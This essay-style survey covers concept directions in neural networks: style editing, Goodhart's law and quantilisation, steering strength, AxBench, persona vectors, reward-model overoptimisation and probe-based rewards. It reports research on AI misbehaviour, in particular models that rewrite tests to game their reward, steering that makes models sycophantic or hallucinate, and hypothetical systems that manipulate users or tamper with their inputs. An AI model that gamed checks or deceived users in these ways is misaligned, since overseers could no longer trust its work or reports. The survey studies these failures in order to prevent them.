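Two methods from 2020 look for directions without labels. GANSpace applies principal component analysis to a generator's early activations. Applying it to the generator's random inputs wouldn't work when they come from a Gaussian distribution with equal variance in every direction, because no direction would stand out. Voynov and Babenko instead train a set of directions together with a second network, which is trained to identify the direction used for an edit from the pictures before and after it. This favours directions whose effects are easy to tell apart. Both methods find recognisable edits, but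 a person still has to look through the results, name those edits and discard the rest. Neither objective rewards a direction for matching a single human concept. For example, Voynov and Babenko's training could favour a direction that always ages a face and adds glasses, because its effect would be very easy to distinguish from the others.

### An artist's style as a single vector

Many recent image generators are *diffusion models*, which start from noise and remove it step by step. Panda, Fein and colleagues (2025), in *LouvreSAE*, edited the pictures of one such model, Kandinsky 2.2, by adding a vector for an artist's style. Kandinsky takes its instructions as a CLIP vector, so they trained a sparse autoencoder with 20,480 features on the CLIP vectors of about five million pictures, many of them artworks. To describe an artist, they kept the features that were active in at least 60% of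 40 reference pictures and averaged each one's values over the pictures where it was active. The decoder turned these averages into one vector, $\Delta$. If $E$ is the vector of the picture to be changed, the edit is simply

$$E_{\text{edited}}=E+\alpha\Delta .$$

Style here means whatever stays the same across an artist's work while the subjects change. This definition needs no theory of art, but it does need the subjects to vary, because if an artist painted only water lilies, the lilies would count as style.

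Panda and colleagues compared the edited pictures with those of other methods. Lower is better for both losses here.

| Method | Style loss (× 10⁻⁵) | Content loss |
|---|---|---|
| LouvreSAE | 1.73 | 35.0 |
| Same method with an autoencoder trained on general pictures | 2.18 | 37.3 |
| InstantStyle | 2.48 | 22.9 |
| StyleShot | 3.74 | 29.2 |
| B-LoRA | 16.3 | 42.5 |

LouvreSAE had the lowest style loss, 30% below InstantStyle's, but its content loss was 53% higher. LouvreSAE scored slightly higher than InstantStyle on a second measure of content, the similarity between the result and a caption (0.26 against 0.24). The methods also run on different image generators, so the table doesn't isolate how much content each method loses in exchange for style.

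A better test changes one setting within the same method. When Panda and colleagues raised the consistency threshold from 40% to 80% of the reference pictures, content loss rose slightly, from 35.8 to 37.1, and style loss rose from 1.55 to 2.40. If the stricter threshold had filtered out accidental subject matter, content loss should have fallen. The changes to content therefore seem to come from the most persistent features rather than stray ones.

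Panda and colleagues plausibly expect features for Impressionist brushwork to be entangled with landscapes, gardens and parks, because the brushwork appears mostly in pictures of those subjects. They report that content occasionally leaks into their style vectors. The same problem occurs with age and glasses, and with Romanticism and trees. They also argue that some changes to a picture's layout are desirable, because layout can be part of an artist's style. Their style loss can't be used to check this, because it still compares Gram matrices, a method from 2015 that ignores layout.

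Panda and colleagues review earlier studies of sparse autoencoders for image models, in which only 10–15% of features were highly steerable. CLIP learned from captions, so even a perfect style vector in it would partly reflect the style words people used in those captions, such as "impressionist".

### Changing the style of a sentence

*Text style transfer* rewrites a sentence to change its sentiment, formality or some other property while keeping its meaning. This requires more than holding the sentiment neuron at a fixed value, because it must also preserve the rest of an existing sentence.

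One way to make a negative review positive is to delete the words that are much more common in negative reviews than in positive ones and fill the gaps with positive words. This works for "The food was awful" but fails for "I'd go back if they paid me", where no single word is negative. Another approach, closer to the search for separate factors, uses an encoder to compress the sentence into a vector and trains a classifier to detect the style from that vector. The encoder is trained to make the classifier fail, and a decoder rebuilds the sentence from the vector with the desired style as an extra input. Some systems add a cycle loss like CycleGAN's. Today one can also ask a large language model for the rewrite, which relies on what the model has learned about how people use a word like "formal".

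Researchers usually measure success with a classifier for the new style and a score for how much of the wording matches the original or a human rewrite. They need both measures because a system that copies its input keeps all the content without changing the style, while one that outputs "Excellent!" for every input can pass a classifier for positive sentiment but loses the content. Between these extremes, systems that change the style more often tend to keep less of the wording.

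Part of this trade-off comes from how content is measured. "You should try the soup" is a good formal version of "u gotta try the soup", but only three of its five words match. A measure of shared words counts the other two as lost content, even though the meaning hasn't changed.

Sentiment transfer has an inherent trade-off between changing the sentiment and preserving the content. For example, "The soup was cold and the waiter ignored us" has no positive version that reports the same events. A system can write that the soup was hot and the waiter attentive, and a sentiment classifier will label the new sentence positive, even though the facts have changed.

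## How exact a concept must be to be maximised

A sentiment classifier can be right about nearly every review that people write and still give a top score to one that another model has rewritten with invented facts. That model searches for sentences that score highly, and some of those are unlike anything in the classifier's training data. Using a concept direction as a system's goal creates the same problem on a larger scale, because the system would search a huge number of possible outputs or plans for the one that scores highest.

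### Directions and regions

Moving an activation a distance $s$ along a direction of length 1 raises its score by $s$, however large $s$ is. A classifier only has to rank real inputs correctly, so its training doesn't determine the score at which the concept should end.

The effect of a small error in a direction also grows with distance. Suppose a probe's direction has a cosine of 0.9 with the concept's true direction, and ordinary inputs vary by about one unit in every direction. The probe's scores have a correlation of 0.9 with the correct ones, which is good enough for many purposes. But moving along the probe's direction until the concept has risen by 10 units also moves the activation 4.8 units in an unrelated direction, and hardly any real inputs lie that far out in that direction.

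The cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors represents concepts as regions instead. According to *Concept Formation*, his criterion is that a natural category is a *convex* region of a space whose dimensions are qualities such as weight and hue. In a convex region, anything between two instances of the concept is also an instance. *From Conceptual Spaces to Quantum Concepts* (2024) reports that Gärdenfors bases this on experiments about how people divide colours, and on how easy convex regions are to learn.

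A region can have an upper limit, so a system that has to keep a room "warm" gains nothing by making it hotter and hotter. But some convex regions have no upper limit. Examples are "heavy", which covers every weight above some point, and the set of all activations that score above a threshold on a direction.

Zhang and colleagues studied what it takes for features in a standard sparse autoencoder to enclose a concept. Each feature is active everywhere on one side of a flat boundary. The region where several features are all active is the overlap of several such half-spaces, which can be closed on all sides. They distinguished *separation*, which counts errors only on observed data, from *approximation*, which also counts errors in the empty space around the data. They proved that a group of features can approximate a concept arbitrarily closely only if the concept is convex, apart from negligible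 exceptions.

Even then, it may take a great many features. For smooth convex concepts, the error bound with $m$ features shrinks in proportion to $m^{-2/(r-1)}$, where $r$ is the number of dimensions the concept occupies. Halving the bound takes twice as many features if $r$ is 3, but about 1,000 times as many if $r$ is 21.

In experiments with artificial clusters in two dimensions, one feature separated a concept from the others perfectly, with an F1 score of 1. When the test also included points from the gaps between clusters, the best group of features scored 0.93 on the same concept. For a harder concept that overlapped three others, the best group in a standard autoencoder scored 0.63. The extra points all lay among the clusters, so this stricter test still did not cover the region beyond all the data, where maximising a concept leads.

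### Searching for something rare

Imagine a detector for good plans that accepts 99% of good plans and rejects 99% of bad ones, when only one plan in a million is good. Among 100 million plans, 100 are good, and the detector accepts 99 of them. It also accepts 1% of the other 99,999,900, which is about a million. So only about one in 10,000 of the plans it accepts is good. The general rule is that the odds before the test, multiplied by the ratio of the two acceptance rates, give the odds after it:

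$$\frac{1}{999{,}999}\times\frac{0.99}{0.01}\approx\frac{1}{10{,}000}.$$

The same detector would be excellent if half of all plans were good, because 99% of the plans it accepted would then be good. The rarer the target is among the options the system considers, the more exact the concept must be. If only one plan in a million is good, the detector can accept only about one in a million bad plans if half of the plans it accepts are to be good. To be 95% confident of a rate that low, someone would have to test it on about three million bad plans and see it reject them all. The probe for harmful requests, one of the best in the literature on sparse autoencoders, was trained on only about 4,000 prompts.

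Requiring three such detectors to agree would also raise the share of good plans to about half, but only if their errors were independent. That is unlikely for probes trained on the same examples.

### When selecting harder stops helping

A maximiser takes the accepted plan with the highest score, so the result depends on the size of the largest errors. *Goodhart's law* is a saying from economics that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that which form applies depends on how often very large errors occur (the tail of the error distribution).

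Let $V$ be an option's true value, $X$ the error, and

$$U = V + X$$

the *proxy*, the score that the system maximises. Suppose that $V$ follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that $X$ is independent of it. The table compares two kinds of error. One follows the same bell curve. The other follows a heavy-tailed distribution (Student's $t$ with three degrees of freedom) that looks much the same in the middle. Half of its values lie within 0.77 of zero, compared with 0.67 for the bell curve. The figures are the average true value of the option with the highest proxy score.

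| Number of options | Bell-curve errors | Heavy-tailed errors | No errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 0.83 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 0.72 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 0.35 | 3.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.44 | 0.03 | 4.86 |

With bell-curve errors, half of the variation in the proxy is error, but selecting by it still achieves 71% of the possible gain, however many options there are. With heavy-tailed errors, adding options helps at first and then hurts. The winner among a million options typically has an error of more than 100, which is so large that its true value hardly affects its rank.

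Ordinary testing could easily miss the difference. Heavy-tailed errors above 10 occur about once in a thousand options, so a test set of a few hundred would probably contain none. The large errors that matter are also those among the options the system searches, which may be quite unlike the test data. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) counts this as a separate source of error, because a finite training set specifies the objective on only part of the input space.

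*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves two results about selecting options with $U \ge t$ as the threshold $t$ rises without limit. Both assume that $V$ and $X$ are independent and that $V$ has a finite mean.

- If the error is *subexponential*, and the tail of $V$ is enough lighter than the error's, then the average value of the selected options returns to $\mathbb{E}[V]$, the average without any selection. Subexponential means roughly that when two errors add up to a huge total, one of them is nearly always responsible for it. "Enough lighter" means that $t^p\,P(V>t)/P(X>t)$ goes to 0 for some $p>1$.
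- If $P(X>t+1)/P(X>t)$ goes to 0, as it does for a bell curve, and $V$ has no upper limit, then the average value of the selected options grows without limit.

Some errors satisfy neither result's conditions. For example, an exponential distribution isn't subexponential, and its ratio in the second condition stays at about 0.37.

Independence is the hardest assumption to defend. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which $V$ follows a standard bell curve, options with values between −1 and 1 have bell-curve errors with variance 4, and all other options have no error. The tails are thin and the proxy is right on average at every value, but nearly all the highest scores belong to ordinary options with large errors, so hard selection misses the excellent ones. Kwa and colleagues say the average value of the selected options approaches 0 as the threshold rises. The limit should be 1, because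 the better ordinary options need slightly smaller errors to pass the threshold. Their conclusion still holds, since the average stays bounded even though much better options exist.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, studied dependent errors. If value and error jointly follow a bell curve, with variances $a$ and $b$ and covariance $c$, then

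$$\mathbb{E}[V\mid U>t]\approx\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\,t$$

for large $t$. This grows with $t$ whenever the value varies more than the error does. With $a=1$, $b=4$ and $c=-1.5$, however, the coefficient is −0.25, so selecting harder makes things worse even though the tails are thin. At least this failure would show up in ordinary data, where the proxy and the value would already have a negative correlation.

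The outcome is worse in their heavy-tailed example, where low values tend to come with large errors. Selecting by the proxy then drives the value towards its minimum of zero. Surprisingly, the value falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, so how errors depend on value can matter as much as how heavy their tail is.

To test whether real proxies have heavy tails, Kwa and colleagues examined two *reward models*, networks that learn from human judgments to score a language model's answers. The scores looked thin-tailed on the whole, although one plot was ambiguous. A search for high-scoring text found a reward only about 1.9 above average, in text that the language model would almost never write. But thin tails guarantee success only if errors are independent of value, and Kwa and colleagues think dependence probably explains why other researchers have seen over-optimisation. They didn't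 study concept directions inside a network, where an optimiser that can change activations directly may also reach points that no text produces.

### Accepting less than the maximum

A system could accept any option whose score passes a threshold. This is a good idea if the threshold lies in a range where people have checked the concept, and the cost is giving up any better options above it. A very high threshold brings back the original problem, since the theorems of Kwa and colleagues are about exactly this kind of selection. There is also an objection that MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes, which is that building a maximiser can be a very effective way to pass a threshold. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a research organisation that works on AI alignment.)

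*Quantilisation*, which Jessica Taylor developed at MIRI, limits how far a system can depart from ordinary behaviour.

1. Choose a base distribution $\gamma$ over actions, such as how likely a person would be to take each one.
2. Rank the actions by the proxy.
3. Pick at random, in proportion to $\gamma$, from the top fraction $q$.

No action then becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was under $\gamma$. For any cost $c(a)$ that is never negative, including costs nobody has thought of, the expected cost therefore satisfies

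$$\sum_a P(a)\,c(a)\le\frac{1}{q}\sum_a \gamma(a)\,c(a).$$

For example, suppose people take a disastrous action once in a million decisions, and it has the highest score. A maximiser would take it every time. A quantiliser with $q=0.01$ would take it at most once in 10,000 decisions.

The bound also shows how selective to be. Suppose the proxy follows a standard normal distribution under $\gamma$ and its overstatement of the true value averages 0.01. In the top 10% by proxy score, the average score is 1.75 and the average overstatement is at most 0.1, so the average true value is at least about 1.65. For the top 3%, this lower bound rises to about 1.93. For the top 0.1%, the average overstatement could reach 10, and the lower bound falls to −6.6. In practice nobody knows the size of the overstatement, so choosing the fraction $q$ to select is partly a guess.

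Limiting how much more likely each action can become works better here than limiting an average over actions. Developers often train language models to get a high reward while penalising their *KL divergence* from the original model, which is the average, over the new model's outputs, of the logarithm of how much more likely each output has become. Kwa and colleagues proved that if rewards are heavy-tailed, a model can reach any average reward with almost no KL divergence by producing extreme outputs very rarely. With the heavy-tailed errors from the table, outputs with errors above 10,000 occur about once in a trillion. Producing them once in a thousand times raises the average score by more than 10, for a KL divergence of about 0.02. With bell-curve errors, the same increase would require a KL divergence of at least 50. A quantiliser with $q=0.01$ would produce those outputs at most 100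 times in a trillion.

But quantilisation also has major drawbacks. It can't find a brilliant plan that people would almost never try. MIRI reports that quantilisers do badly over repeated decisions. Two choices with $q=0.01$ can make a particular pair of actions 10,000 times as likely, and that combination may cause the harm. MIRI also warns about using quantilisers where ordinary actions often have very good or very bad consequences.

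According to the LessWrong post *when to use quantilization*, quantilising gives the best guarantee if the proxy leaves out only harms and those harms could be unlimited. If the harms are bounded, either maximising or imitating is better. If the proxy leaves out unlimited benefits as well as unlimited harms, only imitation has a guarantee. The hidden benefits of what people do may have been cancelling out the hidden harms, and a quantiliser could keep the harms while losing the benefits. The post considers this last case the realistic one for a general, autonomous system, so quantilisation is limited to narrower tasks.

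One can also make the concept narrower. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* gives the example of a concept that includes 3, 5, 13 and 19 but not 4, 14 and 28. Both "odd numbers" and "odd numbers from 3 to 19" fit, but the first also includes numbers well outside the examples, such as −1 and $9^{999}$. A *conservative concept* is a simple rule that accepts as little as possible. A conservative concept of a burrito might exclude poisoned ones even if none appeared among the negative examples, because all the positive examples were safe to eat.

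A conservative concept also excludes good things that are new. "Prime numbers from 3 to 19" is narrower still and fits the examples, but it would wrongly exclude 9 and 15 if the person had odd numbers in mind. A list of the four examples would exclude every new case. The rule also has to apply to the burrito itself, since a poisoned burrito and a safe one can look identical in a photograph. Arbital warns that a powerful enough search might still find a dangerous case inside the narrow boundary, and suggests flagging unusual steps for a person to check.

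Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, work out mathematically how often a system would need to ask for help. In their model, the system faces a long series of situations, and in each one it either acts or asks a mentor what to do. It aims to maximise the product of the chances of avoiding catastrophe in each round. This is much stricter than aiming for a good average, because a 99.9% chance per round gives only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe for 1,000 rounds.

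Their first theorem shows that, in the worst case, a system whose rate of asking the mentor for help falls to zero is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. The second theorem adds conditions under which the rate can fall to zero while the system becomes almost as safe as the mentor. The mentor's policy must come from a known class that a system could learn if mistakes were harmless. Advice must also carry over to similar situations, so that in situation $x$, using the advice given for $x'$ reduces safety by at most $L\lVert x-x'\rVert$, for some constant $L$.

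This second condition concerns how situations are represented, so it is closely related to whether a model's concepts match people's. If two situations that differ greatly in safety have nearly the same representation, advice about one could be disastrous in the other. Asking a mentor also takes up people's time, and the system is guaranteed only to do about as well as the mentor, which is little help with plans that no mentor can judge.

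### Whether human values are a concept to find

Wentworth's 70% chance of a simple embedding of human values covers only the first step of the path he describes in *Alignment By Default*. Developers would then train a second system on data about what people want, with access to the model that contains the embedding. The data would be a flawed proxy, but if they were also noisy, the second system might score best by using the model of human values already in the first.

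The data would have to be good enough to point to human values, yet too noisy to reveal the process that produced the data. Otherwise the system could learn to predict, say, which answers the raters approve of. Wentworth wrote that the right amount of noise may not exist. He gave this step a 10–20% chance of working if the simple embedding existed, which comes to 7–14% after including the chance that it doesn't exist. His own estimate for the whole path was about 10% in the short term and perhaps half that in the long term. He expected the main failure to be a system that only appears to do what people want.

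He later clarified the post, because nearly everyone he had discussed it with had missed the point. He is confident that the inputs to human values (the things people care about, such as trees, cars and other people) are natural abstractions. He is much less confident about the values themselves, which vary more between cultures than the idea of a tree does. The distinction matters for maximising values, because a system could have perfect concepts of a forest, a house and a family but no concept of how many trees are worth felling to house the family.

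Ying and colleagues' probes did well on judgments about whether an action is wrong, so language models represent something about morality along a direction. But those probes only classified examples in a dataset. The same direction would have to be far more exact to guide a search for the least wrong action in the world.

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, replied that "human values" could mean two things. One is what an ideal philosopher would conclude after very long reflection. Byrnes said that he wouldn't recognise this even if someone showed him ten examples, so it is hard to see how labelled examples could point to it. The other is whatever people mean when they use the phrase. A model trained on text would certainly learn that concept, but the concept is full of contradictions. Byrnes expected that a system maximising it would produce many public displays of virtue and do little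 to improve the world.

Byrnes still thought that learned concepts would be part of what motivates future systems, and he preferred more modest concepts, such as following human norms or trying to do what the programmer wants. But he considered 10% much too high without more work on choosing the right concepts, testing systems safely and detecting when a concept breaks down in unfamiliar situations. This seems right to me, because a system can't act conservatively or ask for guidance when it should unless it can detect that a situation is unfamiliar.

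Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of alignment, was more positive about the idea as a deliberate technique. If values are simple to express in terms of what a model has already learned, people need far fewer labels to specify them. For example, about 20 well-chosen yes-or-no examples can pick one concept from a list of a million, if the right concept is on the list and the labels are correct. But Kosoy pointed out that some labels are always needed, and that something still has to connect them to what people really value. She also noted that searching for values inside a model requires assuming what kind of thing they are, which Wentworth had admitted nobody knows yet.

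Kosoy's most serious objection is that a learner might hold several explanations of its data, including a harmful one that predicts everything correctly until a wrong prediction leads to a disastrous, irreversible action. Wentworth thought there were good arguments that this would not be a big problem. Kosoy said some designs could defend against it by having the system ask the user whenever its leading explanations strongly disagree. She thought this defence would be weaker for learning values, because a system might manipulate the user or tamper with its own inputs. Even perfect predictions of everything the user says and does might then not reveal what the user values.

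## Experiments that optimise a concept direction

The theorems about selection predict trouble when a system searches for whatever scores highest on a learned concept. Researchers have run such searches on image classifiers since at least 2015. More recently they have optimised concepts in language models by adding a direction to the activations or by training the weights.

### Pictures that maximise a category

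*Activation maximisation* is the search for a picture $x$ that makes a unit's activation, or the score $s(x)$ for a category, as high as possible. It usually starts from random noise and repeatedly takes a small step that raises the score as fast as possible:

$$x\leftarrow x+\eta\,\nabla_x s(x),$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2015), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, used this method and a search modelled on evolution. They found pictures that a classifier labelled "robin" or "cheetah" with over 99% confidence but that looked to people like static or abstract patterns.

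In the same year, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka at Google got more recognisable pictures by also requiring neighbouring pixels to be similar, as they are in photographs. But the dumbbells in their post *Inceptionism* have muscular arms attached, presumably because few training photographs showed a dumbbell without someone lifting it.

The static and the arms are different kinds of error. Static is unlike any photograph, so the classifier was never trained to classify it correctly. The arms are a mistake about ordinary photographs, like the cages that scored high on one network's "animal" dimension. Penalising unnatural pictures reduces the static but not the arms, because a dumbbell held by an arm looks natural.

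Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, got recognisable animals and objects just by maximising a category's score. The difference was in how they had trained the classifier. In *adversarial training*, the weights $\theta$ minimise the error $L$ on the worst small change $\delta$ to each picture:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big].$$

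An ordinary classifier's boundary can pass very close to a photograph, in a direction where there are no training pictures. Adversarial training pushes the boundary away from the training photographs, so a large rise in the score requires a change that people can see. The same labels can therefore produce boundaries that differ greatly in how well they withstand optimisation. But adversarial training guarantees nothing beyond the distance $\varepsilon$, and it doesn't push the network to separate dumbbells from arms, because an arm is a large and visible clue.

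### How strongly to steer

The simplest way to optimise a concept in a language model is to add its direction $v$ to the activation $h$ at one layer:

$$h\leftarrow h+\alpha v.$$

The experiment with Claude's Golden Gate Bridge feature was a variant of this. The strength $\alpha$ matters a great deal, and Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, worked out its effect in a simplified model. They assume that each word belongs to one concept, that each text contains only one concept, and that the network has learned the training probabilities perfectly. The direction is a difference of means. Let $M(y)$ be the average log-probability of the word $y$ after texts with the concept, minus its average after texts without it. Steering then multiplies each word's probability by $e^{\alpha M(y)}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1:

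$$p_\alpha(y\mid x)\propto p(y\mid x)\,e^{\alpha M(y)}.$$

Here is an invented example with three possible next words, for the concept of baseball.

| Strength | "the" ($M=0$) | "game" ($M=2$) | "baseball" ($M=3$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 1 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2 | 9% | 50% | 41% |
| 3 | 1% | 31% | 69% |
| 5 | 0% | 6% | 94% |

A word gains probability as long as its $M$ is above the current average over all words. Stronger steering raises that average, so even "game", a word that fits the concept, eventually loses probability to "baseball". At moderate strength the model writes about baseball, and at high strength it mostly repeats one word. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also showed that the strength at which a word peaks depends on the text so far, so no single strength suits every prompt. Their tests on eleven language models supported these predictions.

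*Steerable by Design* (2026) measured the decline in Pythia-2.8B, again with difference-of-means directions. At a strength of 0.2, the steered text had a concept score of 0.50 and a combined score for fluency and relevance of 1.01. Doubling the strength raised the concept score to 0.82 but cut the combined score to 0.25. At a strength of 4, the concept score was still rising although the combined score was only 0.04, because the language model judging the text could detect the concept in incoherent output. The concept score is therefore misleading when used alone to choose a steering strength. *From Stories to Features* (2026) reports the same trade-off.

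### Steering compared with asking

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared steering with asking for the concept in the prompt. They took 500 concepts from automatic descriptions of sparse-autoencoder features for two Gemma 2 models. For each concept and steering method, they tried 14 strengths, chose the best one on five instructions and tested it on five others. A language model rated every answer 0, 1 or 2 on how well it expressed the concept, on relevance to the instruction and on fluency. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any rating is zero. Wu and colleagues also tested how well most of the methods detect the concept in existing text.

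| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights (LoRA) | – | 0.615 |
| Direction trained for both tasks (ReFT-r1) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature with a matching description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature chosen with labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
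| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

How well a direction detects a concept is a poor predictor of how well it steers the model. The linear probe and the difference of means detected concepts equally well, but the probe steered less than half as well. Truth directions showed a similar pattern. Using labels to choose the autoencoder feature greatly improved detection but didn't improve steering.

The poor result for sparse autoencoders is partly due to bad descriptions of their features. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) matched features to the topic tags people had put on Stack Exchange posts, then kept the best matches. On several forums, steering with these features did about as well as LoRA did in *AxBench*, though not as well as prompting. This is good evidence that some features have the effect their label suggests. It is weaker evidence about concepts chosen in advance,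 because the experiments covered only topics with a good matching feature. Prompting also scored higher on these topics than on the original concepts, so the topics were probably easier. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as "controlled damage" to the model and consider it more useful for research than for products.

Prompting may work better partly because a fixed vector changes the activations by the same amount at every word. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) trained a method to imitate how a successful prompt changes the activations, with a strength that varies from word to word. It compared well with prompting on *AxBench* but not on more complex instructions.

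*AxBench* measures side effects only by fluency and relevance. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) added tests of knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to jailbreaks, and compared 23 methods, including Heyman and Vandeputte's. On both models tested, every steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than prompting also had worse side effects overall. When the language of the prompt was changed, steering often still produced the concept, but the answers became less fluent and less relevant.

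### Directions for character traits

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes an automatic way to find a direction for a trait, such as sycophancy, from a description of the trait. The method generates prompts that bring out the trait and its opposite. The persona vector is the difference between the model's mean activations for the two kinds of response. Adding these vectors to two open models made the models flatter users, invent facts or talk about unethical acts, depending on the trait.

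Anthropic also used the vectors to counter the effects of bad training data. Subtracting a vector after training reduced the trait but made the model less capable. *Preventative steering* instead adds the vector during training and removes it afterwards. Because the vector already supplies the trait, fitting the data requires less change to the weights. The method limited the trait with little or no loss on MMLU, a common test of knowledge.

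Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, then checked whether preventative steering changed anything else. They fine-tuned three models on data that teaches hallucination, with and without the hallucination vector. In Qwen2.5-7B, the strongest steering cut compliance with one set of harmful requests from 72.3% to 4.4%, while expression of the hallucination trait was still 77%. The vector therefore affected refusals much more than the trait it represents. This may be partly because the training data had weakened refusal and the steering counteracted that. MMLU scores hardly changed, so they did not reveal the side effect. The side effect was desirable in this case, but steering against sycophancy in Llama-3.1-8B raised compliance with the same requests from 8.2% to 11.9%. These figures come from single training runs, so the smaller change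 may be noise.

A trait also doesn't seem to have a unique direction. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) found that ready-made directions for whole roles reduced sycophancy about as well as a direction extracted for sycophancy. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* found that the vector extracted for a trait such as assertiveness changed with the character the model was playing. If trait directions depend on the role, a direction extracted from the ordinary assistant may work less well when the model has drifted into another role, which is when monitoring the model would be most useful.

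### Reward models

The last step of a reward model is a direction too. Developers usually take a pretrained language model and replace the part that predicts the next word with one linear read-out. For an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, the reward is

$$r(x,y)=w\cdot h(x,y)+b,$$

where $h(x,y)$ is the last layer's activation at the end of the answer. People choose the better of two answers, $y^+$ over $y^-$, and training minimises

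$$-\ln\sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big).$$

The main difference from a linear probe is that this training normally changes the whole network, so the activations also adapt to the labels. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, consider that a weakness. When the whole network can change, it can fit a limited set of comparisons in many ways that give different results on new answers. A small probe on a fixed network has fewer ways to fit the same labels.

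The classic measurements of what happens when a model optimises such a reward come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They let a large "gold" reward model stand in for people, used it to label comparisons, and trained smaller proxy models on those labels. They then optimised a language model for the proxy score, either by reinforcement learning or by *best-of-n*, which samples $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score. For best-of-n, the KL divergence from the original model is $\ln n-(n-1)/n$. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the change in the gold score:

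$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the method and the proxy model. Under the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Under the reinforcement learning formula, it peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ and returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times that distance. The proxy score kept rising after the gold score peaked.

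Optimising an inexact concept helps up to a point, but finding that point requires another measure of success. Normally distributed errors that are independent of the true value would not cause the true value to fall with further optimisation, so the proxies' errors must have been either not normally distributed or not independent. Larger proxy models reached higher peaks in the true value, which suggests that a more exact concept can be optimised further before results get worse.

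### Probe scores that choose between answers

A probe can replace the reward model. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) used Gemma-3-1B, a small language model, to generate five replies to each of 10,000 toxic comments. They used a linear probe to select the least and most toxic reply to each comment, then trained the model to prefer the less toxic one. The share of toxic replies fell from 23% to 14% with the probe, and to 11% with a text classifier in its place. Each figure comes from 100 prompts and a single training run, so the fall is only moderately certain. The comparison favours the text classifier, because it was used both to label the probe's data and to judge the final replies.

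Prasad and colleagues used probes to reward Gemma-3-12B for fixing its own false claims. Some probes mark claims that are probably false, and the model decides whether to keep, retract or correct each one. Other probes, trained to imitate a more capable model with web search, score the retraction or correction. These probes are small attention networks rather than single directions. The reward multiplies the probe's score by ratings for legibility and relevance, which discourages nonsense.

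The full system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Only 10 of those 58 points came from the model making fewer false claims to begin with. Another 35 came from inserting corrections while the model was still writing, which improved the text that followed, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. With the same monitoring and inserted corrections but no training, the original model hallucinated roughly 31% less, so much of the benefit didn't depend on optimising the probe score. The trained model still made about 63 checkable claims per answer, so its 10-point improvement didn't come from saying less.

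Prasad and colleagues also used the probes to pick the best of $n$ samples from the untrained model. The share of successful corrections kept rising up to $n=256$, a KL divergence of about 4.5, so it showed no visible peak under a moderate amount of selection. However, the model that judged success had also supplied the probes' labels, so this test could miss errors that the judge and the probes share.

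Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, tried to stop small language models from cheating. They trained the models to write programs and let them rewrite the tests that determined their reward. To find a "shortcut" direction, they took the average difference between 60 pairs of sentences, with one sentence in each pair about gaming a measure and the other about respecting its purpose. None of the sentences concerned programming. Scores on this direction separated cheating from other attempts with an AUROC of 0.97, compared with 0.51 to 0.57 for directions such as verbosity and formality.

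They then used the score as a penalty. Let $z$ be an attempt's score relative to other attempts in its group, in standard deviations. If $z$ is positive, the reward $r$ becomes

$$r'=r\,\big(1-\alpha\,\sigma(z)\big).$$

The table shows results for the model Phi-4-mini with $\alpha=2$. The researchers measured problem-solving without giving the model access to the tests, so cheating couldn't raise its score.

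| Training | Cheats when it can | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Can rewrite tests, no penalty | 99.9% | 1.2% |
| Can rewrite tests, direction removed while the model writes | 72.3% | 6.1% |
| Can rewrite tests, penalty from a language-model judge | 31.6% | 8.1% |
| Can rewrite tests, penalty from the shortcut score | 24.9% | 12.0% |
| Can't rewrite tests, no penalty | 2.5% | 15.2% |

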